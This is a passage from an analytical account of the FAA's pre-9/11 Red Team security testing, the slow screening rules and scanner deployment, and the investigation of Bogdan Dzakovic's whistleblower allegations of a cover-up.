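Dzakovic disagreed with the remedy as well as the pace. He blamed the operators for the misses and thought the newer machines were expensive and ineffective. If he was even partly right, the FAA was asking Congress for equipment while the operators' inattention, which it could have started working on immediately, continued largely as before.

The FAA had achieved much faster results at the same airport in 1989, when Pan Am corrected its violations within a week of a meeting between the head of the agency and the airline's chief executive. High-level pressure would probably have achieved less in 1996. Pan Am had been breaking rules that it could simply start to obey, but an executive's order would not have helped screeners recognise a bomb on a poor black-and-white image.

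Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that "no action was taken" over Frankfurt. Blunk's account contradicts this, but he was describing his own work, and the investigators did not cite any training records or minutes of his meetings. Dzakovic could hardly have known what Blunk was doing, since nobody had told the team. The Inspector General's staff found a "marked lack of feedback" throughout the programme and thought it had led Dzakovic and other agents to believe that managers were not pursuing corrections at all.

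### Garvey and Mead on whether anything changed

At a hearing in May 2003, Timothy Roemer, a former congressman on the 9/11 Commission, asked Garvey what had stopped the FAA from carrying out the Red Team's recommendations. She replied that in her experience the FAA had carried out "many, many, most of them, nearly all of them". She said it might have rejected a few as the wrong policy, and she offered to look into any it had not implemented. Earlier in the hearing she had told the commissioners that the team's findings influenced screener training, led to changes in the CAPPS passenger-selection system and helped to change the rules for matching bags to passengers.

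All of these are changes to national policy, which the Red Team's parent staff existed partly to bring about. They are real evidence against the charge that the FAA ignored the team, but they do not show that any particular airline fixed a checkpoint after failing a test there. No one can check the "nearly all" claim, because the FAA never published a list of the recommendations and headquarters did not track what happened to the faults behind them.

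Mead objected that whatever the airlines did in response to the findings had not produced permanent improvement, because his own auditors and investigators kept going back and getting through. He did not dispute that the FAA had passed the findings on to airlines and screening companies. In his written statement, he also called the FAA's oversight, enforcement and rulemaking "often ineffectual in achieving permanent improvement".

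Roemer asked Mead whether testers had got through at the same rates as before, and Mead did not give a figure. His office's published access control figures fell, though, which suggests that airports could improve, at least for a while. Mead's claim that improvements did not last is therefore easier to defend than a claim that there were none.

He and Garvey could both be right, because she was counting the measures the FAA had adopted and he was looking at whether testers still got through. High staff turnover alone could undo a correction. At 400 percent a year, the rate Mead reported for some airports, a screener stayed for three months on average. If an airline retrained its screeners after a failed test and they left at random at that rate, about 37 percent would remain after three months and about 14 percent after six. In practice, new recruits probably left soonest, some experienced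 screeners stayed for years, and most airports had lower turnover. Even so, a single round of retraining could not have had a lasting effect at the airports with the highest turnover unless the airline also gave the same training to new hires.

Early in 2001 Lynne Osmus, then the deputy head of CAS, took steps to give Red Team members better feedback, ask for their views and circulate their findings more widely, according to the Office of Inspector General. Garvey recalled that in the summer before the attacks the new deputy, whom she did not name, met the team and told them that the FAA had to do a better job. That meeting may have been one of the steps Osmus had begun earlier in the year. With better feedback, agents could have retested faults that airlines said they had fixed, provided that CAS also made retesting part of their job. The team stood down that September, before anyone could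 tell whether the effort was working.

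## Why stronger screening rules and spending were delayed

The Red Team's agents found inexperienced screeners and old X-ray machines at airport after airport. Fixing these problems required new rules for the airlines or more money from Congress, not just better feedback for the team. In October 1996 Congress ordered the FAA to write the most important of these rules, which would let the agency regulate screening companies directly. The FAA had not issued it by 11 September 2001.

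### Pay, training and turnover

Some screening companies at many of the largest airports paid new screeners $6 an hour or less, and at a few airports they paid the federal minimum wage of $5.15. Gerald Dillingham of GAO gave these figures in April 2000 at the Senate Subcommittee on Aviation's *Oversight Hearing on Aviation Security* (2003). At one airport his staff visited, screeners started at $6.25, while a fast-food restaurant there paid $7.

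Annual turnover among screeners averaged 126 percent at 19 large airports between May 1998 and April 1999. The often-quoted figure of 400 percent describes only the worst airports. Turnover was 416 percent in St. Louis and 375 percent in Atlanta, but 53 percent at Kennedy airport in New York and 37 percent in Honolulu. At one airport, companies trained 993 screeners in about a year, and 142 of them remained at the end.

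Accounts of the length of training differ. Mead later put it at about 15 hours, while GAO reported that the FAA required 12 hours in the classroom. A U.S. Senate committee said in a report that year that eight hours was typical in the United States and 40 was the prevailing standard in the industrialised world. France required 60 hours.

Better pay for screeners would have cost very little per passenger. At the House Subcommittee on Aviation's hearing *Aviation Security (Focusing on Training and Retention of Screeners)* (2000), Flynn said there were about 18,000 screeners. If all of them worked full time, a raise of $2 an hour would have cost about $75 million a year, or 15 cents for each of the roughly 500 million passengers who went through US airports annually.

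No single airline had much reason to pay for better screening. Passengers could see how long the lines were, but the FAA kept detection rates secret. James Oberstar, a congressman who had served on the Pan Am 103 commission, recalled a Lufthansa sign in Frankfurt, across from a US airline's counter: "Tired of waiting in line? Fly us. The lines are short." An airline's safety also depended partly on screeners it did not pay. GAO found that several passengers had carried loaded guns through one checkpoint and onto a flight, and were caught only when they were screened again for a connecting flight.

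The contractors were even less able to raise wages. Airlines often took the lowest bid, and contractors' gross margins ran from 4 to 7 percent. If a company spent three-quarters of its revenue on wages, a 10 percent raise would have cost 7.5 percent of revenue and wiped out its margin unless the airline agreed to pay more. Thomas Vaiden of International Total Services, a contractor at about 108 US airports, said that when his company found good people, it tended to lose them early to other airport employers. The airlines themselves offered better pay, insurance and free flights.

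Dillingham said GAO had heard that screeners' pay stayed low because there had been no incident, so raising it was a much lower priority than getting passengers onto the plane. Flynn acknowledged the resulting turnover problem, saying that at 400 percent turnover, "it is difficult to train people to sharpen pencils".

### The rule to certify screening companies

GAO recommended performance standards for screening in 1987. In 1996, after the crash of TWA 800, the White House commission also asked for them, and the 1996 act directed the FAA to certify screening companies and set uniform standards for them. In March 1997, the FAA published an advance notice, which requests comments before an agency proposes a rule. It received 20 comments, most of which favoured national standards.

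In May 1998 the FAA withdrew the notice. It wanted to judge screening companies by their scores on Threat Image Projection, and it needed another six to eight months to find out whether the software worked. The FAA's *Certification of Screening Companies* (1998) gave this technical reason and did not mention an unfavourable comparison of costs and benefits.

The FAA had some reason to wait, because a company that could lose its certificate for poor screening should be judged by a reliable measure, and the FAA's own field tests, which used a shifting mix of easy and hard objects, were unreliable. But the software was delayed. The FAA had planned to start installing it on existing X-ray machines in April 1998, until hardware and software problems forced the agency to buy about 1,380 new machines instead. These would not reach every airport until the end of fiscal year 2003, so the FAA had to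 look for other ways to set its standards anyway.

Not every part of the rule depended on the software. The FAA could have required 40 hours of training in 1998 and added the performance standards later. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison proposed roughly this in April 2000. She said five years was "too long to wait" for the full rule, and her bill would have made the FAA improve its training requirements by that September.

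The FAA validated the software in January 1999 and published its proposal a year later. Airline associations asked for 90 more days to comment, and the FAA's *Certification of Screening Companies* (2000) extended the comment period and announced two more public meetings. When Oberstar asked why the final rule would take until May 2001, Flynn said the FAA would need about a year after comments closed on 4 May 2000 to analyse them, do the economic analysis and finish the rulemaking. He blamed the earlier delay on manufacturers, whose forecasts for the X-ray equipment the FAA had believed.

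The FAA had not issued the rule by the end of May 2001. That September, Route Fifty (2001) reported that the agency expected to issue it in the coming weeks. The rule would require screeners to complete 40 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job, with an FAA test after each. It would also let the FAA withdraw a company's certificate if its screeners did not meet requirements. After the attacks, Congress moved screening to the government, and the TSA dropped the proposal because the FAA would no longer have screening companies to certify as it had planned.

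The rule's effect on pay is hard to estimate. Flynn thought the government should set performance standards and let them raise wages indirectly. Longer training alone would have given companies little reason to raise pay. At an airport with 400 percent turnover, going from 12 to 40 classroom hours would have added 112 paid hours a year for each position, or about $670 at $6 an hour. A company could have saved that much by keeping the same person all year, but the savings would have covered a raise of only 32 cents an hour. The threat of losing the certificate would have mattered more, if companies believed the FAA would carry it out.

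### Was the rule worth its cost?

John Duncan, who chaired the House subcommittee, said the FAA expected the rule to cost the airlines $300 million over ten years. That is $30 million a year, or about 6 cents a passenger. A regulator has to weigh such a cost against attacks that may never happen. Let *C* be the annual cost of a measure, *L* the loss from a successful attack, *e* the fraction of that loss the measure would avert on average, and *p* the annual probability of an attack that existing security would not stop. The measure pays for itself if

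*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The table gives the break-even probability for *C* = $30 million, using illustrative losses. The first row assumes a loss of roughly $1 billion, for a disaster that kills 270 people, as Lockerbie did, and destroys a large aircraft, with each life valued at $3 million. The second row multiplies this by twelve, the number of US airliners that Ramzi Yousef's group may have meant to bomb over the Pacific in 1995. The third represents an attack that also does great damage on the ground and to the wider economy.

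| Loss from the attack | Measure averts 10% | Measure averts 25% | Measure averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30% a year | 12% a year | 6% a year |
| $12 billion | 2.5% a year | 1% a year | 0.5% a year |
| $100 billion | 0.3% a year | 0.12% a year | 0.06% a year |

In the middle column, the rule is worth its cost if, without it, terrorists would destroy one airliner about every eight years or carry out a $100 billion attack about every 800 years. An official who pictured another Lockerbie could reasonably have thought the rule cost too much, while one who pictured a much larger attack would have thought it well worth the money, even if both considered an attack unlikely.

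Past incidents were not enough to show which side was right. GAO noted in 2000 that no major security incident had struck a US airliner in nearly a decade. If the probability of such an incident was the same every year and the years were independent, the formula used for the Frankfurt tests gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 26 percent on that annual probability after ten years without one. Every figure in the table except the 30 percent is below that bound, so the record was consistent with the rule being either worthwhile or a waste of money. The record was also useful for the next decade only if terrorists behaved as they had in the 1990s.

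Leaving out the rare, very large attack can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that causes $1 billion in losses and a 0.2 percent chance of one that causes $100 billion. The expected annual losses are $20 million and $200 million. A rule that averts a quarter of them is worth $5 million a year if the analyst counts only the smaller attack and $55 million with both. But nobody in 2000 could have shown that the annual chance of the larger attack was one in 500 rather than one in 50,000.

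The Red Team's results affect this calculation through *e*. Thomas Hartwick, who led a National Research Council study of security equipment, told the House subcommittee that British experience suggested training could improve security by at least a factor of two. GAO was more cautious and said only that better-paid foreign screeners "may" perform better. If Hartwick was right and detection doubled, screeners who had been catching 40 percent of weapons would catch 80 percent, and two-thirds of the attacks that used to get through would fail. If they had been catching 10 percent, as Dzakovic suggested, doubling would stop only a ninth of those attacks. With a $1 billion loss, the break-even probability is about 4.5 percent a year in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Worse test results could therefore make this remedy look less worthwhile, although they strengthened the case for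 more drastic measures.

### Twenty years of scanners

Spending on equipment was also slow. Flynn told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA knew it needed well over 1,000 explosives scanners to search every checked bag. The White House commission had recommended a capital budget of $100 million a year, which would buy about 50 scanners a year along with other equipment. At that rate the job would take at least twenty years, with the last machine arriving around 2017, which Flynn wrote "did not indicate urgency."

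By the middle of 2000, airlines were using 101 screening machines at 37 airports. Deploying the remaining 900 or so would have taken another 18 years. The government would have had to buy about 180 a year to finish in five years, at an annual cost of roughly $180 million before installation.

More money might not have been enough, because airlines made little use of the scanners they had. Alexis Stefani of the Inspector General's office told the House subcommittee that more than half the machines searched fewer than 225 bags a day, although the FAA had certified them to search 225 an hour. Flynn replied in his Senate testimony that, wherever a machine was in place, airlines were scanning every bag belonging to passengers selected by CAPPS, and that this was the programme's purpose. He also said searching all bags with the existing technology would cause "intolerable delays".

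Airlines could have scanned more bags at quiet times of day. The government bought the machines, but the FAA expected airlines to pay for running them, so an airline that scanned extra bags would have borne the labour cost and any delays. In 1998 Stefani's office also asked for a study of how many bags operators needed to see each day to stay proficient, but two years later the FAA had not done it.

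The FAA's *Security of Checked Baggage on Flights Within the United States* (1999) proposed that airlines either screen checked bags or match them to passengers, which was cheaper. Matching would have made a bombing like Lockerbie harder, but it would have offered no protection against a bomber who boarded the flight with his bag.

### Airline pressure and the FAA's duties

The airlines lobbied against some security rules. Oberstar said they hired William Webster, a former FBI director, to argue against the 1990 commission's recommendation to check ten years of an airport worker's history. By Oberstar's account, Webster told him that the check would be costly and that looking for unexplained gaps in employment would work as well. The FAA's rule covered five years and required a criminal records check for an unexplained gap of 12 months. Stefani pointed out that 61 percent of felony convictions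 led to probation or to an average of six months in jail, so many convicted felons would have had no such gap.

This is good evidence that airlines got one rule weakened, since Oberstar was describing a meeting in his own office. But the Air Transport Association, which represented the major airlines, publicly supported the idea behind the certification rule. It called for certifying screening companies in September 1996, and its head of security, Richard Doubrava, told Congress in 2000 that the industry strongly supported the idea. He did worry that the bureaucracy would be "over-burdensome" and that small local contractors might give up the work. An airline could well favour a rule that made contractors answer directly to the FAA, since the airline had until then taken the blame for their mistakes.

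The contractors had more to lose. Vaiden asked the FAA to excuse current screeners from the new training and said that, without federal help, the cost might deal "a debilitating blow to aviation security". He also objected on practical grounds that the proposal would bar companies from starting to train recruits until their background checks and drug tests came back, when his own company was already short of people to staff its lanes.

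The larger dispute was over who should pay. The 1996 act required the FAA to report by January 1997 on whether airports or the government should take over some of the airlines' security duties. According to GAO, the FAA delivered its report two years late, based it partly on an internal study from 1991, and recommended no change because the industry had not agreed on one. In 1997, the FAA had estimated that security at the largest airports alone would cost the government, airports and airlines nearly $3 billion over ten years. Two airport associations wanted initial federal funding, followed by higher charges on passengers. The airlines opposed the higher charges and wanted Congress to pay for the scanners directly.

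Senator John McCain told the 9/11 Commission that "time after time" Congress had set a goal, only for industry complaints or diverted funds to get in the way. He added that Congress shared the blame. He also said GAO had named industry resistance and a lack of funding as two significant obstacles to better aviation security.

Critics have often attributed the delay to the FAA's conflict of interest. For decades the law required it to both promote and regulate civil aviation. Congress removed the promotional duty in the same 1996 act that ordered the certification rule, but the agency's staff and working habits did not change immediately. In 2003, Max Cleland, a member of the 9/11 Commission, still described Garvey's old job as "safety and promotion." The conflict probably made the FAA slower to impose costs, but it doesn't fully explain the delay, because the FAA did propose a rule that it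 expected to cost airlines $300 million.

Flynn's account suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the FAA delayed while it sought consensus. By 1995 he and his colleagues were convinced that permanent security standards had to rise, but they also believed that expensive changes needed "a broad national consensus". They turned to an advisory committee to build one, and it set up a working group on 17 July 1996, a few hours before TWA 800 exploded. Waiting for consensus can slow an agency that is neither corrupt nor indifferent, because anyone who would have to pay for a change can delay it by continuing to disagree.

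### A low threat at home

The best defence of the FAA is that security matched the danger as officials then understood it. Flynn told both congressional subcommittees in 2000 that the terrorist threat to US aviation was higher abroad than at home. Garvey similarly told the 9/11 Commission that the intelligence she saw showed a growing threat, but mostly to targets overseas. Four years after leaving the FAA, Flynn still said that the security baseline had been "adequate for the conditions of low threat that prevailed".

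His argument allowed for weak checkpoints. He reasoned that the FAA could tighten security quickly when a threat appeared, and that terrorists capable of beating the airport defences would have to plan and rehearse in ways that intelligence agencies would notice. He had seen this work early in 1995, when investigators uncovered Yousef's plot and intelligence reached the FAA in time for it to impose emergency measures across much of the world. None of the airliners was lost. In terms of the break-even formula, the government would pay for costly measures only while *p* was high.

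Raising security only in response to warnings saves a great deal of money if the warnings are reliable. If officials get warning of only half the attacks, the other half meet only ordinary security. Some improvements also take too long to start after a warning. An airline can start matching bags within days of an FAA order, but it cannot give a new screener a year's experience that quickly, and no emergency order could have produced 900 scanners. The tests had been showing the weaknesses in screener experience and equipment for years.

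Officials also had reasons to doubt that warnings would come. Flynn called the threat higher abroad, but in the same testimony he said that members of foreign terrorist groups were present in the United States and that a few groups had well-established capabilities there. McCain warned at the Senate hearing that another major tragedy "may be inevitable" and named Osama bin Laden. FAA analysts had considered suicide hijackings in 1999, though the agency's planning still centred on bombs.

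On 17 July 2001, eight weeks before the attacks, the FAA published a security rule in the Federal Register (2001). It described terrorists' growing willingness to kill indiscriminately and the difficulty of recognising members of loosely organised groups once they were in the country. That difficulty weakens Flynn's defence, because a plan to raise security in response to a warning depends on someone recognising the attackers first.

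## The whistleblower complaints and what investigators found

By the time the FAA published that rule in July 2001, at least three of its current or former security agents had complained about airport security to people outside the agency. After the attacks, one of them, Bogdan Dzakovic, formally accused his managers of a cover-up, and the government had to investigate.

### Warnings before the attacks

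Dzakovic first complained within his own department. He told the 9/11 Commission that in August 1998 he wrote to Garvey about a "serious culture of gross mismanagement" in FAA security, and that she never replied. He had sent a copy to Rodney Slater, then the Secretary of Transportation, who replied and advised Garvey to look into some of his points. Dzakovic said nothing came of it.

Around the same time, Dzakovic and Steve Elson went to the department's Inspector General. According to Dzakovic, a senior official there said that an earlier Inspector General, Mary Schiavo, had caused political trouble by being aggressive towards the FAA, and that the office had been gentler with the agency since she left. Dzakovic said the official later told him he could do nothing against the FAA without "a dead body and a smoking gun". Dzakovic did not name the official, so the remark is hard to check.

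The two agents then went to GAO. Bob Monetti, whose son had died on Pan Am 103, joined some of the meetings. GAO's staff were very worried by what they heard but said they took their orders from Congress and had no power to make the FAA act. So the agents took their documents to members of the transportation subcommittees that oversaw the FAA. Dzakovic wrote that the members "did nothing". Congress held hearings on screeners in the spring of 2000, but nothing links the hearings to the agents' visits.

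On 18 May 1999, an FAA special agent in Boston also wrote to the Inspector General's office, describing Logan airport as "in a critical state of non-compliance with Federal Aviation Security Regulations". The complaint concerned ordinary compliance, which the FAA's own field offices were supposed to enforce. Dzakovic told the Commission that the Inspector General took no action. Dzakovic quoted only part of one sentence from the complaint, so it is unclear what the agent thought was wrong at Logan.

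Brian Sullivan was a risk management specialist for the FAA in New England until he retired in January 2001, according to AviationPros' *TSA Misusing SSI to Avoid Embarrassment, Liability, Former FAA Special Agent Charges*. That April he turned to television, helping a local station test Logan's checkpoints on camera. According to the station's own account, Boston 25 News' *Former FAA agent discusses possible Logan Airport ‘vulnerability’*, screeners waved through an employee in a wheelchair who was carrying a fake suspicious device. They also passed an unopened photographer's bag that could block X-rays and another bag that the testers had locked with plastic zip ties. FOX 25 News (2001) broadcast the tests on 6 May, along with similar ones in Rhode Island.

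The next day Sullivan wrote to Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts to ask what protection there was against a terrorist willing to destroy himself and everyone else on a plane. "With our current screening system, this is more than possible, almost likely," he wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?* quotes the letter and reports that Kerry passed it to GAO. Hansen's report for NBC News, *Security Warnings Went Unheeded* (2001), says instead that Kerry asked the Inspector General to investigate and that the FAA replied that it was continuing "to address security issues raised by the video presentation". Hansen dated the letter to August. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* mention an email that a former FAA agent sent to the agency's leaders that month, so there may have been more than one message.

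The broadcast is weak evidence of how often Logan's screeners failed, because a television producer chooses what to show and the station didn't say how many attempts it made. But the FAA could have checked the station's findings within days by sending the Red Team to Logan with similar bags. According to the Commission's notes, the team did not test Logan's checkpoints in the two years before the attacks. In the FAA's ordinary evaluations from that period, Logan's main checkpoints scored at or above the national average for X-ray and physical searches, but below average for metal detection. An official who saw only those results would have had little reason for alarm.

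People who received these warnings about the FAA tended to pass them back to the agency. Slater referred Dzakovic's letter to Garvey, and the FAA answered the complaint Sullivan had sent to Kerry.

### The disclosure and the referral

About a month after the attacks, Dzakovic filed a disclosure with the U.S. Office of Special Counsel. If the office finds a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure reveals serious wrongdoing, it requires the department concerned to investigate and report back, rather than investigating the claims itself. The whistleblower may then comment, and the Special Counsel judges whether the report is complete and its findings appear reasonable.

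| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About October 2001 | Dzakovic files his disclosure |
| 5 February 2002 | Elaine Kaplan, the Special Counsel, refers it to Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates the investigation to Mead |
| 16 August 2002 | Mead sends his report |
| November and December 2002 | Dzakovic and his lawyer comment, after which Kaplan's office asks Mead to clarify several findings |
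| 30 January 2003 | Kaplan asks Mineta what the TSA has changed, whom it has held accountable and what work Dzakovic is doing |
| 24 February 2003 | Admiral Loy, the head of the TSA, replies |
| 6 March 2003 | Mead's staff interview Dzakovic again at Kaplan's request |
| 18 March 2003 | Kaplan sends her conclusions to the President and Congress |

At the referral in February 2002, Kaplan had decided only that Dzakovic's claims were credible enough to need investigating. Salon's *The last line of defense* went further, describing his official status as a whistleblower as meaning, in essence, that he was telling the truth. Kaplan's judgment on the findings came thirteen months later and did not support his allegation of a cover-up.

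### Orders not to retest

Dzakovic's broadest allegation was that Flynn and Boivin suppressed the team's results and told agents not to return to airports that had done especially badly. Both men had retired by the time of the investigation and "adamantly denied" the allegation, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. They and other former team members said that retesting was not the Red Team's job. Mead's staff accepted this and pointed to the 1994 charter, which did not make anyone responsible for follow-up.

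If retesting was never part of the job, agents would usually have stayed away from failed airports without being ordered to, so the shortage of retests is not evidence of suppression. A manager may still have given such an order. On that question, the investigators relied on the word of the two men Dzakovic accused and some support from other agents.

Dzakovic replied that the team never repeated its nationwide checkpoint tests after the dismal results of 1997 and 1998. Mead's staff answered that these tests were a special project to check the field offices' figures. That explains why the project ended, but if the tests had shown those figures to be badly wrong, a second round would have been the obvious way to check whether the figures had improved.

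His other example, Frankfurt, is a poor one because the FAA sent the team back for a second round after the first 13 misses. He also told the Commission that the FAA never again let the team test "in this manner" at a foreign airport. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of equally bad results at a second European airport in 2000 and 2001, unless the team used a different method there. Kaplan attributed the lack of retesting to poor management decisions, and the evidence supports that explanation better than it supports a general ban.

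### San Juan, April 1998

The most specific allegation concerned the baggage-matching test at San Juan. Dzakovic said that when Carrie Hancasky told the airline's station manager about the failed test, the manager replied, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security." Dzakovic telephoned Boivin, who, by Dzakovic's account, told him to stop testing and leave the remark out of his report.

Hancasky did not recall the remark. Boivin did not recall the mission, but he denied that he would have told anyone to omit such a thing. Mead's staff found the team's written report, and the remark was not in it. The remark would be missing if Dzakovic left it out on orders, but also if the manager never said it.

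Hancasky's memory deserves some weight because she had no obvious wish to protect the FAA. She later contributed to Dzakovic's rebuttal of the investigation and, by his account, her career suffered for it. But Mead's staff were asking her about one sentence from about four years earlier, and she didn't say that the manager had never made the remark.

Dzakovic's account changed. In the version that Kaplan referred to the department, Boivin had told him to write no report on the trip and never to return to San Juan. He then told Mead's staff that he had written a report and omitted only the remark. In May 2003 he told the Commission that security had broken down among crowds of cruise-ship passengers at an unnamed airport, apparently San Juan. He said his manager ordered him "not to make a written report on this". He may have meant a report on the breakdown rather than on the whole trip, which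 would be consistent with what he told Mead's staff. But a report does exist, and the team returned to San Juan in each of the next three years.

The order to stop testing has an innocent explanation. The charter told agents to stop when they found a serious lapse, and Hancasky could no longer work undercover there because she had identified herself to the station manager. The remark attributed to the manager is harder to dismiss. If the airline did drop security whenever the airport was busy, it had a much bigger problem than the faulty manual baggage matching for which the FAA wrote it up.

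### Advance notice of CTX tests

Nobody disputes that in August 1999 Boivin ordered agents to notify local FAA security managers before CTX tests. He said he did it to save money, because agents kept arriving to find a machine out of order or no trained operator on duty. He also said the agents asked only about the machine and its operators and did not give an exact date or time. Several of them agreed. Mead's staff found his reason plausible because they had often come across broken CTX machines in their own tests.

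Dzakovic did not remember broken machines being a problem before the order. He told the Commission that agents had to give notice "a couple of days" ahead, which would have narrowed down the date even if nobody stated it. He also said the order covered other kinds of tests, and he offered a witness. The witness agreed to an anonymous telephone interview, then withdrew for fear of retaliation.

The order broke the charter's rule that tests should be unannounced. Mead's staff reasoned that Boivin had written the charter and could change it, though they thought it poor practice to do so by email. Dzakovic said that Ed Kittel dropped the policy soon after taking over as acting manager.

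The main evidence that advance notice changed the results was that every device was detected on the two missions for which Dzakovic gave it. He told the Commission that CTX machines normally detected only about a third of the team's devices, even in ideal conditions. If he had taken five bags on each mission and each bag had been an independent test, the chance of detecting all ten at that rate would have been (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000.

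That calculation is misleading because the bags on one mission were not independent. They went through the same machine, often with the same operators, and some airports presumably had a well-maintained machine and a good crew. Dzakovic had taken part in missions with full detection before the order existed. Counting missions makes more sense than counting bags. If screeners find everything on a share *q* of unannounced missions, the chance that they do so on two missions in a row, without help from the notice, is *q*². That chance is 4 percent if *q* is one in five and 11 percent if *q* is one in three.

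There may also have been a third mission to count. Mead's staff found that Dzakovic took part in one that reported a failure in August 1999, immediately after the order. If he gave notice for that one too, the relevant chance is that of at least two perfect missions in three:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

This is about 10 percent if *q* is one in five and 26 percent if it is one in three. Nobody has published the true value of *q*. His two missions were a good reason to look at everyone else's results, but they could not settle the question.

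The before-and-after comparison by Mead's staff, which showed a slight rise in failures, is also weak because many of the "after" missions were run without notice. According to Dzakovic, most agents stopped giving it. If notice lowers the failure rate by *d* percentage points, and agents give it on a share *c* of missions, the overall rate falls by only *c* × *d*. Suppose notice cut failures from 67 percent to zero, but agents gave it on only one mission in ten. The overall rate would then have fallen by less than 7 points. If the switch to harder test objects that Dzakovic described added 9 points, the overall rate would have risen by about 2 points, even though notice prevented every failure on the missions that had it.

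The comparison still shows that the order did not make CTX look better in the team's overall results, even if managers hoped it would. We can infer little from this about what Boivin intended.

### Tests that managers dropped

Dzakovic also said that the team was "gradually working its way out of a job". He told the Commission that whenever the team found a serious weakness, managers restricted that kind of testing, until almost all of the team's domestic work was on CTX machines by 1998. He told Kaplan's office that the team's binder of statistics would show this.

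Mead's staff went through the binder and found no such pattern. They said the team had continued all its regular kinds of tests despite high failure rates. Dzakovic said managers had prohibited checkpoint tests after 1998, but Mead's staff said the team had continued to check X-ray screening, metal detectors and hand searches with wands against the airlines' standard security programme.

Their list of special projects gives Dzakovic a little more support, because the only entry after 1998 is the evaluation of explosive-detection dogs. The team may have kept up its routine checks while taking on fewer ambitious projects. Mead's staff themselves told Kaplan that the team should have done more aggressive penetration testing.

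The motive is hard to establish because the team got bad results almost everywhere, so any test that ended, for whatever reason, would probably have been one that airports were failing. To show that managers dropped tests because of failures, Dzakovic needed some tests with good results that managers had kept. The FAA was also spending heavily on CTX machines, so it had an ordinary reason to want them tested.

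Mead's staff reported which kinds of tests continued but gave no numbers. Annual counts would have helped in assessing Dzakovic's complaint. A drop from 200 checkpoint tests a year to 10, for example, would support him even though checkpoint testing had continued. Neither Mead nor Kaplan addressed Dzakovic's claim that the FAA had cancelled tests with firearms after poor results.

### The screener in Reno

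The last main allegation concerned the screener in the Reno study who was exceptionally good at finding physical test objects but had one of the worst TIP scores. Dzakovic said that Tony Fainberg, who ran policy and planning for CAS, told him to leave her out so that the software would look better.

Fainberg denied this, saying he would have had no motive because one unusual screener would not have made an appreciable difference. David Hobbs, who led the team in Reno, told investigators that to his knowledge the study had excluded nobody. Mead's staff found no evidence for the allegation, and Kaplan's letter attributed this to conflicting testimony.

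Fainberg's argument about motive is wrong for a study this small, because leaving out one person could turn a doubtful result into a convincing one. Suppose this screener beat all nine others and, among those nine, everyone with a high TIP score beat everyone with a low one. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranked screeners into two groups of five. In 19 of them the high-TIP group does at least this well, as measured by the sum of the ranks, so chance alone would produce such a result about 7.5 percent of the time. Without her, the high scorers all beat the low scorers, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 126, or 0.8 percent of the time.

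These scores are hypothetical, and a possible motive does not show that Fainberg did anything wrong. Eric Neiderman of the FAA's Technical Center called the exercise a "paper study" that was not meant to be definitive. The exercise's timing was sensitive, however, because the FAA was then planning to base its rule for screening companies on TIP scores. No published document shows whether the Reno results influenced that plan. The investigators could have nearly settled the dispute by publishing whether the final data covered nine screeners or ten, but they did not.

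### Mismanagement, but no proven cover-up

Mead found "programmatic weaknesses" in reporting and correcting faults, and "considerable merit" in Dzakovic's concerns about coordination. His report did not use the words "gross mismanagement". Kaplan concluded that the weaknesses amounted to gross mismanagement and had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety, both of which are categories of wrongdoing that her office deals with.

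Some of the evidence counts strongly against a cover-up of the team's results. Headquarters received a report on every mission, passed summaries to the field offices and wrote to the airlines. Flynn described the Frankfurt failures in a letter to the German authorities and used those failures to press for better equipment. Managers may still have steered the team away from places where it would find more problems, since they could have done that without hiding any reports.

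Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "cover-up". When commissioner Timothy Roemer asked about it at the hearing, Dzakovic said that someone else would have to define a cover-up, "but in my opinion they covered up our results, did nothing with it". Another commissioner, John Lehman, asked whether the cause was industry pressure, bureaucratic inertia or something else. Dzakovic blamed pressure from airlines and "blatant incompetence" among many managers. He also said that nobody gets ahead in government by constantly turning up bad news. Mead could probably have agreed with much of that.

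Kaplan thought it unsurprising that Dzakovic, after years of seeing nothing change, believed managers were ignoring the findings on purpose. She added that security suffered just as much whether or not they were. But the remedy depends on the explanation, because new procedures can fix a headquarters that loses track of its own letters but won't do much about managers who ignore findings deliberately.

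Dzakovic also accused the FAA of deceit about the attacks themselves. On 11 September he was working in an FAA operations centre that recorded a report of a gun on American Airlines Flight 11 and included it in a summary for Garvey. The FAA later said there had been no gun and, according to Dzakovic, at first denied that the summary existed. The Commission concluded in its notes that the report was mistaken. The supposed shooting victim was in the seat where witnesses placed a man whom the hijackers had stabbed, and the two flight attendants who telephoned from the plane described knives but no gun. GAO could not corroborate the report either. If FAA officials did deny having the summary, they were apparently hiding a mistaken report.

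### Who investigated

Dzakovic's strongest complaint about the process was that Mead's office had a stake in the outcome. He, Elson and the agent who wrote about Logan had all taken their concerns to that office before the attacks. If Mead had found that FAA managers knowingly hid a danger, his own office would have faced questions about what it had done about it. Mineta could have avoided this conflict by giving the case to someone else.

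Dzakovic went further and told the Commission that the office had "falsified" its investigation. He said it took the Red Team's files but did not mention the evidence in them, left out his documents and failed to interview many of his witnesses. Mead's report names seven witnesses besides Dzakovic. Three of them, Flynn, Boivin and Fainberg, were the men he had accused. Elson, a former team leader who shared his general view, is not among the seven.

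Mead's staff told Kaplan that they had considered all the relevant documents. They interviewed Dzakovic for a third time in March 2003 and learned nothing that changed their findings. Mead's staff had also begun their own tests of airport access control in late 1998 and published results that embarrassed the FAA, so his office had not simply ignored airport security, despite what the unnamed official told Dzakovic.

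Kaplan had a partial check on Mead. The Government Accountability Project, whose lawyers represented Dzakovic, had interviewed witnesses itself, and Dzakovic submitted more than 500 pages of documents and statements to her office. She therefore had his side of the evidence when she decided that Mead's findings appeared reasonable. But her staff took their follow-up questions to Mead's staff, and nobody independent of the department re-examined the mission files. The finding that no evidence supported a cover-up is credible, but it would be more credible if it had come from an office that Dzakovic had not already warned.

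### Accountability

The law requires a department to describe in its report any disciplinary action it has taken. Kaplan had asked specifically about this, and Loy replied that none of the former Red Team members would work on covert testing at the TSA. He wrote that this removed any concern about "continued questionable performance by the former Red Team members".

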